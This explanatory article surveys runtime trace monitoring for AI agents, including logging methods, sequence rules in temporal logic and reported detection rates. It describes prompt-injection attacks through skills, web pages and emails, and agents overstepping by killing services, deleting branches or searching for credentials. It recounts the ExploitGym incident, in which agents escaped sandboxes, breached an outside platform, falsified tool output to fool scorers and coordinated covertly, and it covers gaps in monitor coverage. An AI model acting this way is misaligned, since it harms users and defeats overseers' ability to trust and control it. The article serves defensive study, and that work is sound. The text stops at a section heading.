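# Monitoring the execution traces of AI agents for living-off-the-land techniques and resource exhaustion

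## Why single actions are not enough

Runtime trace monitoring is a security method for AI agents. A monitor reads the sequence of actions an agent takes on a computer, along with their effects on the machine, and raises an alarm when the sequence is suspicious. An agent can do harm through a series of ordinary, permitted actions, so a simpler safeguard that checks each action separately may approve them all.

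### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness or scaffold, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and some standing instructions and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a request to act, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request may take hundreds of tool calls.

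An agent's final message is a poor guide to what it did. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main product is often the code it has changed on the user's machine. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that may report it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anyone looking for harm needs a record of the agent's actions and their effects as well as the conversation.

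The trace is the record of a run: its messages, tool calls and results and, where the operator logs them, events from the operating system. The trajectory is the run's ordered sequence of actions and states. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms, while NIST, the US standards agency, describes trajectories as "sequences of actions" in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The distinction is useful because an action can be part of the trajectory and leave nothing in the trace.

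The operating system carries out an agent's tool calls through processes, which are running programs that can start other processes. Ordinary processes have no direct access to the disk or the network. To open a file, start another program or make a connection, a process makes a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware. One tool call can set off thousands of system calls. For example, a command to run a project's tests starts a process, which starts further processes, which read and write files. *AgentLoupe* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing agents from inside the kernel, reports that the same request leads to a different set of system actions on each run. A defender therefore cannot simply list in advance the system actions that a request should produce.

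### Harm done with ordinary tools

A living-off-the-land technique is an attack step that uses legitimate tools already on the system in place of malware. For example, an intruder might copy a customer database to an outside server with the machine's own file-transfer program. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) issued a guide to these techniques with the NSA, the FBI and several foreign agencies. According to the guide, the techniques work because the tools are already present and trusted, administrators use them for their jobs, and the activity leaves few of the usual signs of compromise, such as a known malicious file. CISA's red teams, who attack networks with the owners' permission, use the techniques often, and defenders rarely notice. Agents make such attacks harder to detect because an agent with access to a command line does nearly all its legitimate work through the same tools.

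Deferred execution means preparing an action at one time and having it run later, often by another process or in another session. An agent that writes a deletion script on Monday and schedules it for Friday night has deferred the deletion. Persistence is a change that lets code or instructions take effect again after the session ends. For example, a new login key on a server lets its holder return at any time. A job scheduled to run every night is both deferred execution and persistence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in the user's place. By default, the classifier blocks persistence through login keys or scheduled jobs.

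Resource exhaustion means using far more CPU, memory, tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for) or money than the task needs. A simple example is an agent that reruns the same failing test all night without changing anything between attempts.

The actions used in living-off-the-land techniques and resource exhaustion also occur in legitimate work. A nightly backup runs as a scheduled job, and compiling a large program can occupy every processor for an hour. A monitor that raised an alarm at every such action would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

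### Three permitted actions, one forbidden result

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a deployment failed. The agent takes three steps:

1. It reads a configuration file, which contains the database password.
2. It compresses the project folder, including that file, into an archive.
3. It uploads the archive to a public file-sharing site.

Company policy allows each step. The agent needs the configuration file for its diagnosis, compressing a folder is routine, and developers want agents to be able to upload logs for bug reports. Yet together the steps have sent the password outside the company, which the policy forbids.

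A filter that judges each action and keeps no record of it bases its verdict at step *t* on that action alone, *f(aₜ)*. At the third step, that action is an upload of an archive to a permitted site. In another run, the filter could receive exactly the same input for an archive that holds only harmless logs, so it must give the same verdict. It can block both uploads and make the agent less useful, or allow both and let the password out. Rewording the upload rule does not help, because the fact that distinguishes the two runs is in the earlier steps. Opening the archive to search for passwords would help here, but that checks the state of the machine, not just the action. A monitor with memory computes *g(a₁, …, aₜ)*, a verdict on the action given everything before it.

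The monitor's memory can be very small. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Its monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It moves from the first to the second when the program first reads a file, and any later attempt to send violates the policy. This is a sequence rule, meaning that whether an action violates it depends on earlier events in the same trace. If an upload counts as sending, the rule catches the leak above at step three. But it also flags an agent that reads the project's public documentation and then posts a bug report, so a usable rule has to remember more, such as which file the agent read and whether its contents are secret.

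A person who approves each action can remember the earlier ones, but may stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic describes this as approval fatigue, and built the automatic classifier partly because of it. It reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of approval requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since the rate would also be high if most actions were harmless.

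The same problem arises when a user deliberately splits up a harmful request. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a decomposition attack as a harmful aim *h* divided into sub-requests *q₁, …, qₖ* that together accomplish *h*, though none does so individually. Since the harm has no single location, the benchmark assigns it an interval of the trajectory. The interval starts at the evidence onset *E*, the first point where the agent commits to anything harmful. The goal onset *O* is the first agent message that commits to *h* itself. The interval ends at the execution onset *O*ₑₓₑ꜀, which is the first tool call at or after *O*, or *O* itself if no tool call follows, so *E ≤ O ≤ O*ₑₓₑ꜀. An alarm may still prevent the harm if it comes within this interval, but after that it can only document it.

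### Trace monitoring as a proposed defence

The description of the method that joins these threats together comes from Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, a security analysis published in March 2026. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that takes instructions through instant messages and can run commands with high privileges on its owner's machine. The analysis divides an agent's operation into five stages:

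- initialization, when the agent loads its instructions, settings and plugins
- input, when it takes in user requests and outside data
- inference, when it reasons and draws on its memory
- decision, when it selects tools and their parameters
- execution, when it acts on external systems

Each stage has its own defences, and those at the execution stage are designed for cases where the earlier ones have failed. One is a sandbox that blocks unauthorized system calls at the kernel. Another carries out changes in a reversible environment, so that the system can undo damage. Runtime trace monitoring comes between these two. Deng and colleagues describe it as a shift "from isolated action inspection to stateful trajectory monitoring", where "stateful" means that the monitor keeps a record of earlier events. It uses heuristics to look for living-off-the-land techniques, deferred execution loops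 and suspicious patterns of CPU or memory use.

The paper proposes the method, defines it in two sentences, and gives no detection or false-positive rate for it. A table in the paper shows the execution layer as the only one that covers arbitrary code execution, privilege escalation, data theft and spread to other machines, but the table lists design objectives, not test results. The design therefore depends on a component that nobody had measured in this form to cover these four threats.

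The paper does offer case studies. In one, a user told OpenClaw that a suspicious crawler had appeared and asked it to eliminate the risk completely, with no need for confirmation. The agent listed the machine's network connections, picked out two suspicious addresses and tried to block them, but the firewall program was not installed. It then tried to tighten the settings of its own gateway, the service that connects it to the user, but a restriction on file paths stopped it. Finally, it tried to restart the gateway, but the system's service manager could not find the service. The agent then killed the running process and attempted a manual restart, which cut the connection and left the web interface unreachable. Each step was a reasonable response to the one before, but the sequence ended in an outage.

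Deng and colleagues read this as an agent drifting beyond its authority, and in their main text they call the request a basic diagnostic one. That is debatable because the user's prompt asked for complete elimination and waived confirmation. Their remedy for this case is a check at the decision stage that would compare the evolving plan with the user's objective. The case is good evidence that inspecting single steps can miss a destructive run, but weaker evidence that a monitor at the execution stage would have caught it. Their other relevant case, in which the agent assembles a harmful script through harmless-looking file writes, fits trace monitoring better.

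The idea of monitoring execution traces is much older than AI agents. Schneider's paper concerns mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it before it breaks a policy, and the field of runtime verification has long checked traces against formal specifications. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the defences that ship with agents as mostly rule-based, but adds that some of the rule engines maintain state, so not all existing defences look at actions in isolation. Still, there has been little research on weaknesses in how agents act. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% concerned attacks on what the agent reads, and four papers (4.7%) concerned weaknesses in how it acts.

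### Who causes the harm

A harmful trajectory can have three origins. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, file or email, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. A user may also misuse the agent, either openly or through a decomposition attack. Finally, the agent may exceed its task without anyone prompting it to. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which covers an agent that uses a web browser, makes the same division into website, user and model. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 everyday tasks and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five of these, including an email sent to the wrong recipient, were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe.

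More serious examples of the third kind appear in Anthropic's internal incident log. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction. Another hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other credentials. An intruder who had just gained access to the machine might well do the same, and a monitor could not distinguish the two by the commands alone.

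The source of harm determines what a monitor should compare an agent's actions with. If the harm comes from planted instructions or an overreaching agent, the monitor can check whether the actions match the user's request. If the user is malicious, that check fails, and the monitor needs another standard, such as the operator's policy. Published work does not always cover all three sources. NIST's request for information covers hijacked models and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective, but it excludes the misuse of agents for cyberattacks. A monitor that performs well against one source of harm may not have been tested against another.

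### Measuring a monitor's errors

Three measures describe how well a monitor separates harmful runs from harmless ones. Suppose it has examined 1,000 runs, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful runs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags (18 of 20, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged runs that are harmful (18 of 67, or about 27%). Because harmful runs are scarce, nearly three in four of a monitor's alarms can be false even when it does well on the first two measures.

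A classifier's false-positive rate can be much higher per run than per action. Anthropic's auto mode became the default for new sessions in most Claude Code plans in August 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, the mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of real actions in which the agent had overstepped. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. Both rates are per action. If errors were independent, a harmless run with 200 such actions would have a 55% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰).

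These measures can quantify the value of memory. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that connects related fragments of an attack across many conversations, with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. It detected 85.0% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 4.30%, while a standard monitor had a false-positive rate of 9.01% at the same detection rate. Over the test's 27,200 harmless conversations, these rates correspond to roughly 1,170 and 2,450 false alarms. Because the monitor's memory spans separate conversations, the result does not show how much a monitor gains from remembering earlier steps within one trajectory. The result also depends on the attack leaving enough related fragments for the monitor to group.

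## Recording what the agent does

A monitor can check only the events in the trace, so an operator must first decide where to record them. The harness can log the messages and tool calls that pass through it. The operating system can log what the resulting processes do. Cross-layer tools collect both records and try to match them.

| Where the operator records | What the record holds | What it lacks |
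|---|---|---|
| Application (the harness) | Prompts, model replies, tool calls and the output they return | What a script does once it has started |
| System (the kernel) | Processes, opened files, network connections | The request behind them |
| Across both layers | Both records, with links between them | Certainty that each link is correct |

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap in application logs with an agent that checks a bibliography for invented references. The agent uses a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that developers supply for a type of task. An attacker has added an instruction to run a script that supposedly refreshes a cache. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server and then performs the expected check. The trajectory contains one tool call, which finished without error, while the system log shows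 a process opening a key file and connecting to an unknown host.

The same gap exists in harmless runs. In a real run of the bibliography task, one tool call made 35 connections to a database of publications to look up seven titles. Sysdig, a security company, says about seven processes are visible to the kernel for every action in an agent's log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. Sysdig released this figure with its own product, which records at the kernel, and the announcement gives no sample size or method.

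System logs have the opposite weakness, because they don't contain the user's prompt. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that in these logs, an agent writing a data-analysis script looks the same as a compromised agent writing a malicious one. The prompt would distinguish them. Without it, a monitor can't check an agent's actions against the user's request and has to rely on general prohibitions such as "never read a private key".

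### Logging inside the application

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, divide what an application can log into three "surfaces":

- operational: calls to the functions of the agent's own program, with their arguments, results and duration
- cognitive: prompts and replies, along with any reasoning or plans that the model provides
- contextual: requests to outside systems, such as websites, databases and file stores

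AgentTrace wraps each public function of the agent's program. The wrapper writes a "start" event, runs the original function, and then writes a "complete" or "error" event. For the contextual surface, AgentTrace relies on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software. OpenTelemetry's tools modify common web and database libraries to report each request. Every event carries a timestamp, an identifier for the operation, and an identifier that links related operations. An analyst can use these to follow a plan to the database query it produced.

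AlSayyad and colleagues report no experiments. They call the overhead minimal but give no measurement, and they do not test whether the logs help anyone detect an attack. Because the wrappers and modified libraries work inside the agent's program, they do not record what a separate script does when the program starts one. The cognitive surface also depends on the model provider. Bühler and colleagues note that some providers return the model's reasoning encrypted, which leaves the operator with a list of actions and no reasons for them.

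### Logging from the kernel

The kernel handles every system call, so it is a natural place to record the scripts and other programs that the agent starts. On Linux, a common way to do this is with eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), which lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel. The kernel first checks that each eBPF program will finish and use memory safely, because a faulty one could crash the whole machine. The administrator attaches the program to a type of event, such as the start of a process, and the program runs each time that event occurs. It can then pass the details to a monitor outside the kernel.

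AgentSpy runs the agent in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and logs the system calls of the agent and of every process it starts. It then analyses the log in two ways, one for reliability and one for security.

The reliability analysis reduces each run to the commands it executed, the files it used and the hosts it contacted, with a count for each. To compare two runs, AgentSpy converts the counts of each type into shares. If *pᵣ* and *qᵣ* are the shares of resource *r* in the two runs, their similarity for that type is

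*S = Σᵣ min(pᵣ, qᵣ) / Σᵣ max(pᵣ, qᵣ)*

Suppose one run makes all its connections to host A, while another splits its connections equally between A and B. The similarity for hosts is then (0.5 + 0) / (1 + 0.5), or one third. A value of 1 means that the runs used the same resources in the same proportions. AgentSpy averages the similarities for commands, files and hosts.

Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each with three models. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more similar to each other than a set that included runs of another task. This test was easier than real monitoring, because the researchers chose the other task to be as different as possible, while a monitor would usually need to spot a small deviation as the agent does its assigned task. With one of the models, repeated runs of the same task had an average similarity of only 0.60, which fits AgentLoupe's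 finding that the same request leads to different system actions each time.

Bühler and colleagues also used the system log to find behaviour that ordinary tests had missed. Two of the researchers inspected the records of the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. They found activity unrelated to the task in 16 combinations (18%), including six (7%), all involving the same model, in which the agent had read the files used for grading. Some of the unrelated activity, such as unrequested web searches, was not serious. In 15 combinations (17%), at least one run had reached the result without using the guidance in the skill.

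For the security analysis, the researchers used five attacks, each hidden in a skill's script, and ran each task five times with an instruction to run the script and five times without that instruction. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of them (78%). It raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs, but those are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A monitor that falsely flags 9% of harmless runs would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 32 runs. All four misses came from the same attack, a backdoor whose harmful effect would come only at a later step.

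### Matching requests with their effects

AgentSight uses eBPF to record both an agent's traffic with its model and its system events. The traffic is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight attaches probes to the encryption library functions that handle the readable text. Other probes record system events such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to a host. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes that do not descend from the agent.

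AgentSight then links the model's replies to system events using three kinds of evidence:

- Process ancestry: the process that acted descends from the agent.
- Time: the event came shortly after a reply from the model, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Arguments: a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

A match on all three signals is good evidence of a link between two events, but Zheng and colleagues go too far when they write that the signals definitively establish cause and effect. Two events can be close in time by coincidence, especially when several agents share a machine, and delayed effects are harder to match to the reply that led to them.

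In a staged test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's documentation led to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent followed them, reading a system file of user accounts and sending it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model read the result and concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. Neither log alone would have been enough for this, because only the joined record contained both the user's request and the outgoing connection. But the test covered only one attack, and Zheng and colleagues give no detection rate or false-positive rate.

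Both projects measured how much recording slows an agent down. AgentSight added 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% to the running time of three tasks, an average of 2.9%, with three runs in each condition. Bühler and colleagues made 12 comparisons with ten runs in each condition and found no significant difference. In eight of them the median run was faster with recording on, which the recording cannot have caused. Standard deviations ranged from 7% to 85% of the median running time, so even ten runs could reveal only a large effect. AgentSight's average is therefore only a rough estimate, but neither project's results suggest that the slowdown is a serious obstacle.

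### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of what it did. An append-only log protects against this by letting software add entries but not change or delete them. AgentTrace writes append-only logs, but its logging software runs inside the agent's program and stores many of the events in local files, whose safety depends on their permissions. AgentSpy's recorder is separate from the agent but runs in the same virtual machine, and AgentSpy copies the records out after the run. To protect the log during the run as well, an operator can send each event immediately to a machine where the agent cannot write.

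An incident in July 2026 tested these protections. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well agents can exploit software flaws, when some of the agents broke out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' runs. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that the agents put considerable effort into tampering with their own records. The agents' reasoning suggests the tampering was meant to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators.

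The agents could edit some logs inside their own environments, but the transcripts did not come from those logs. Wijk and colleagues saw no case up to July 13 of an agent changing existing entries in the real record. However, at least 96 transcripts (about 7%) contained falsified tool output. The cases they noticed were small tests, and they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. Most likely, OpenAI is referring to the stored entries, which stayed intact, and the agents falsified some output before it was logged. If so, an append-only log would have preserved the false output.

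A second record from another layer helps because a mismatch between the two is a warning sign. Sysdig's chief technology officer similarly argues for recording at the kernel because an agent can misreport a tool call but cannot rewrite its interactions with the system. That holds only while the agent does not control the machine. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent gained full administrative rights on the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox, which would also have put a kernel log on that machine at risk.

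### Volume and privacy

Deferred execution is a reason for operators to keep traces for a long time. If a script runs on Friday night, the explanation may be in Monday's trace. In the July incident, the relevant history went back to May, when agents had begun leaving notes for one another.

Complete system logs are very large, so recorders leave out part of what they could collect. AgentSpy omits frequent calls that do not name a file, host or program, including most operations on files that are already open. Its log still shows that a process opened a file, but not how much it read. An operator can therefore use the log to check a rule against opening private keys, but not a limit on how much data an agent may copy.

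Reading traces can cost more than storing them. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models over six days, or about $300 per transcript, although the sum also covered analysis of the agents' messages to one another. They still had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Few operators could afford to examine every run in such detail.

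Long storage also creates a privacy risk. AgentTrace stores raw prompts and the addresses and headers of web requests, and headers often contain login tokens. AgentSight captures the agent's exchanges with the model in readable form. In the earlier failed deployment example, a full application log would contain the database password. AlSayyad and colleagues do not discuss removing secrets or limiting how long operators keep the logs. An operator who keeps everything for months accumulates credentials and private conversations that an intruder would want. Masking known secrets and deleting message text sooner than system events would reduce the risk but leave investigators with less evidence.

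### Which runs the monitor covers

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions. They covered many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the July incident began, so they could not detect it there. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate itself after the incident, and the outside investigators did not assess its safeguards.

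OpenAI discovered the agents' role because of an alert from system monitoring, not from the agents' transcripts. On July 19, a security tool flagged unusual requests involving the credentials of an internal package server, from which the agents could install software. By then the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for six days. OpenAI had recorded important signs earlier, but had not connected them or responded fully. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the package server to exchange messages. On June 27, a security tool detected a scan of the internal network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop.

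The incident also shows the limits of reading each trace separately. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board on the package server. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. A single trace might show only an agent leaving an oddly named folder on a server it had permission to use. The coordination becomes clear when an investigator compares many traces or reads the shared server's records. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had at some point received assignments that originated with one coordinating agent. To find such links, a monitor needs to search for the same files, hosts or credentials across runs, as the stateful monitor in the previous section did across conversations.

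After the incident, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in training or evaluations. It also began adding sensors to individual machines and setting a common minimum level of system monitoring across its research environments. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, examined the monitoring system as of July 21, before these changes, and found gaps that could have let agents act unmonitored. They estimated that the system could have covered only about 75% to 94% of the internal activity of agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes. By November, monitoring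 covered all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Incomplete coverage lowers the detection rate. If monitored and unmonitored runs were equally likely to be harmful, a monitor that detects 90% of the harmful runs it reads would detect about 68% of all harmful runs at 75% coverage, and 85% at 94% coverage. The July incident suggests that the true rate could be lower, because OpenAI had also deliberately reduced other safeguards in the unmonitored evaluations. An operator can measure coverage by comparing the list of runs that started with the list of traces that reached the monitor. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI*, an Italian news report on the exercise, the researchers advised OpenAI to verify that monitoring takes place. They also recommended checking agents at regular intervals during a run, since a review after the task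 is finished may come too late to prevent harm.

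## Writing rules over sequences of actions

The most direct way to define which traces are suspicious is to write rules. A rule always gives the same result on the same trace, and an investigator can see exactly why it raised an alarm. But its author has to anticipate the harmful pattern and describe it precisely enough that the rule doesn't flag legitimate work.

### Rules about the next call

Several rule languages for agents focus on the tool call the agent is about to make. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule consists of a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For example, a bank transfer might trigger a rule that checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a preset action or make the model re-examine its plan. Formally, a check can use the whole trajectory, but most of the published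 examples examine only the pending action, for instance by checking whether a script contains a deletion command.

Wang and colleagues tested the language on an agent that controls a robotic arm. Their rules stopped every hazardous task, but the agent also completed fewer of the safe tasks (54.26%, down from 58.62%). However, they wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks, so the result doesn't show how well the rules would work against unforeseen hazards.

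*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of permitted and forbidden calls, with conditions on their arguments, and blocks any call the list doesn't cover. The list changes during the run. For example, a user might ask an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The email contains a request for a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so a language model proposes adding the tools for reading emails and posting to Slack. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name.

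After each proposal, a solver (a program that decides logical formulas) checks whether the new list would permit any call that the old one did not. If it wouldn't, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval, so planted instructions cannot silently widen the agent's permissions.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. In this test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. The initial list alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from deriving narrow permissions from the user's request, an approach that depends on the user being honest.

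### Keeping state

The memory a sequence rule needs depends on what it has to distinguish. Schneider's rule against sending after reading needs only a flag, such as "the agent has read a secret". A limit of three transfers per hour needs the times of recent transfers. A rule that the user must approve each deletion needs a set of approved objects, because with a single flag, approval to delete a temporary file would also allow the agent to delete a database.

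As *A decidable policy language for history-based transaction monitoring* (2009) points out, an efficient monitor processes only the new events at each step rather than rereading the whole trace. It updates its record and checks the next action against that record.

A monitor can also guarantee that a run never breaks a rule if it checks each call before the harness runs it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves this for a system in which a solver tests each proposed call against the trace so far. Each call that runs leaves the trace compliant, so the whole run complies. If the model fails to propose a compliant call within a fixed number of attempts, the system returns an error.

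A monitor can catch a violation during a run only if a partial trace can break the rule. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example of a rule that the agent must eventually close every file it opens. No partial trace can break this rule, because the agent may still close the file later. The system therefore checks such rules only after the run ends, which is too late to prevent harm. A defender can sometimes rewrite such a rule to refer to past actions. For example, "the agent must eventually run the tests" could become "the agent must not deploy the program until it has run the tests".

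### Stating a rule in temporal logic

Programmers can write the record-keeping for each rule by hand, but the resulting code is hard to audit or reuse. Temporal logic lets them state the condition on the history directly, and a general-purpose monitor works out what to store. Kekatos and colleagues, in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). "First-order" means that a rule can refer to particular objects, such as a file or a payee, and "metric" means that it can set time limits. Their rule for destructive actions is:

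*□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))*

The symbol □ means "at every point in the trace", ∀*a* means "for every object *a*", the arrow means "if … then", and ◆ means "now or at some earlier point". The whole formula means that whenever the agent takes a destructive action on an object, there must already have been an approval for that object.

A time limit makes the rule stricter. In one example from Kekatos and colleagues, the agent may export data only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. The monitor accepted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. They wrote the logs themselves, so the example shows what the language can express but not how well such rules detect attacks.

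### Two runs with the same three calls

Kekatos and colleagues illustrate the value of history with two runs from AgentDojo's banking tasks. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money.

| Tool call | Legitimate run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Finds a supplier's invoice | Finds a planted request to "pay the March difference" |
| Look up transactions | Finds the supplier's account among past payees and payers | Finds the same history |
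| Send money | Pays the supplier's account | Pays the attacker's account |

The last call alone does not reveal the attack, because both are transfers to a valid account number. The difference is where the number came from. The supplier's account appears in the transaction history, while the attacker's appears only in the text of the email. A rule can express this as:

*□ ∀p. (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p))*

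The agent may transfer money only to a payee *p* that has already appeared in the account data. In both runs, the monitor adds the supplier to its set of known payees after the transaction lookup. At the third call of the run without the attack, the monitor finds the supplier in the set and allows the payment. In the attacked run, the attacker's account is not in the set, so the monitor raises an alarm.

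### Replaying recorded attacks

To measure how well such rules work, Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for MFOTL. They used AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, including 123 harmless runs and 6,680 runs with a planted attack. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of those 6,680 runs. They also used STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful final step.

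They started with five generic rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one type of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- operating a device or changing a configuration

| Recorded runs | Runs flagged | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

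The false-positive rate is far too high for automatic blocking. If 20 of every 1,000 runs were harmful, as in the earlier example, these rules would produce about 14 correct alarms and 287 false ones, a precision of about 5%. Kekatos and colleagues recommend the generic rules only for selecting runs for human review. The false-positive rate is also uncertain because there were so few harmless runs, and its 95% confidence interval is 22.0% to 37.8%.

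The results varied greatly by type of task. In banking, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because moving money is a normal part of the work. In travel booking, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. Across the 22 models with recorded AgentDojo runs, the detection rate ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and the false-positive rate from 16.7% to 34.8%.

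### Why the generic rules ignored history

Each AgentDojo run has a single user message, which sets the task, and the agent then works alone until it finishes, so the user never gets a chance to approve an action. The condition "there was an earlier approval" was therefore always false, and the rule "no deletion without approval" had the same effect as "no deletion". Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a plain list of risky keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

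STAC has several user messages per attack, but only three of its 483 chains (0.6%) contain a user's approval before the harmful step. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent must get confirmation before it changes a booking or an order. In 52.5% of these runs, the user gave permission before the change. Approvals are therefore common where the interaction allows for them, but τ-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot be used to measure a detection rate. The generic rules still need a fair test on runs that contain both approvals and attacks.

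The monitor also has to recognise approvals and risky actions. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by keywords in their names. Their list of approval words originally included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matched every tool with "Slack" in its name. Adding a user to a Slack channel therefore counted as an approval and stopped the rules from raising alerts for the rest of the run. Correcting this and a similar error raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the false-positive rate from 31.7% to 29.3%.

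Even after the correction, the keywords matched the hand-assigned labels for only 47 of 54 tools (87%). When the researchers used the hand-assigned labels instead, detection rose to 79.9% and the false-positive rate to 43.9%, so the choice of labels mattered about as much as the choice of rules.

### Tracking where the payee came from

The rule about known payees does depend on history, because the traces included account data. On the banking runs, Kekatos and colleagues compared it with the generic rule about moving money. They also compared a generic rule with a refined one for emails in AgentDojo's office tasks. The refined rule flags a recipient only if no earlier tool result had the address in a contact field.

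| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Banking: any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office: any sending of data without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

In banking, the refined rule reduced false alarms from 11 to six of the 25 harmless runs (44.0% to 24.0%), but it missed 53 more of the 576 successful attacks than the generic rule did. Twenty-five runs is a small sample, but the larger set of runs from all models confirms the effect. There, the refined rule removed false alarms on 75 of 700 harmless banking runs. It could not have added any, because it only narrows the generic rule.

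An operator would use many rules at once, so a run that a precise payment rule clears may still trigger another rule, such as one that flags every deletion. When Kekatos and colleagues applied both refinements within the full set of rules, the false-positive rate across all four types of task fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%. The detection rate barely changed, from 69.9% to 69.4%.

### When the alarm comes

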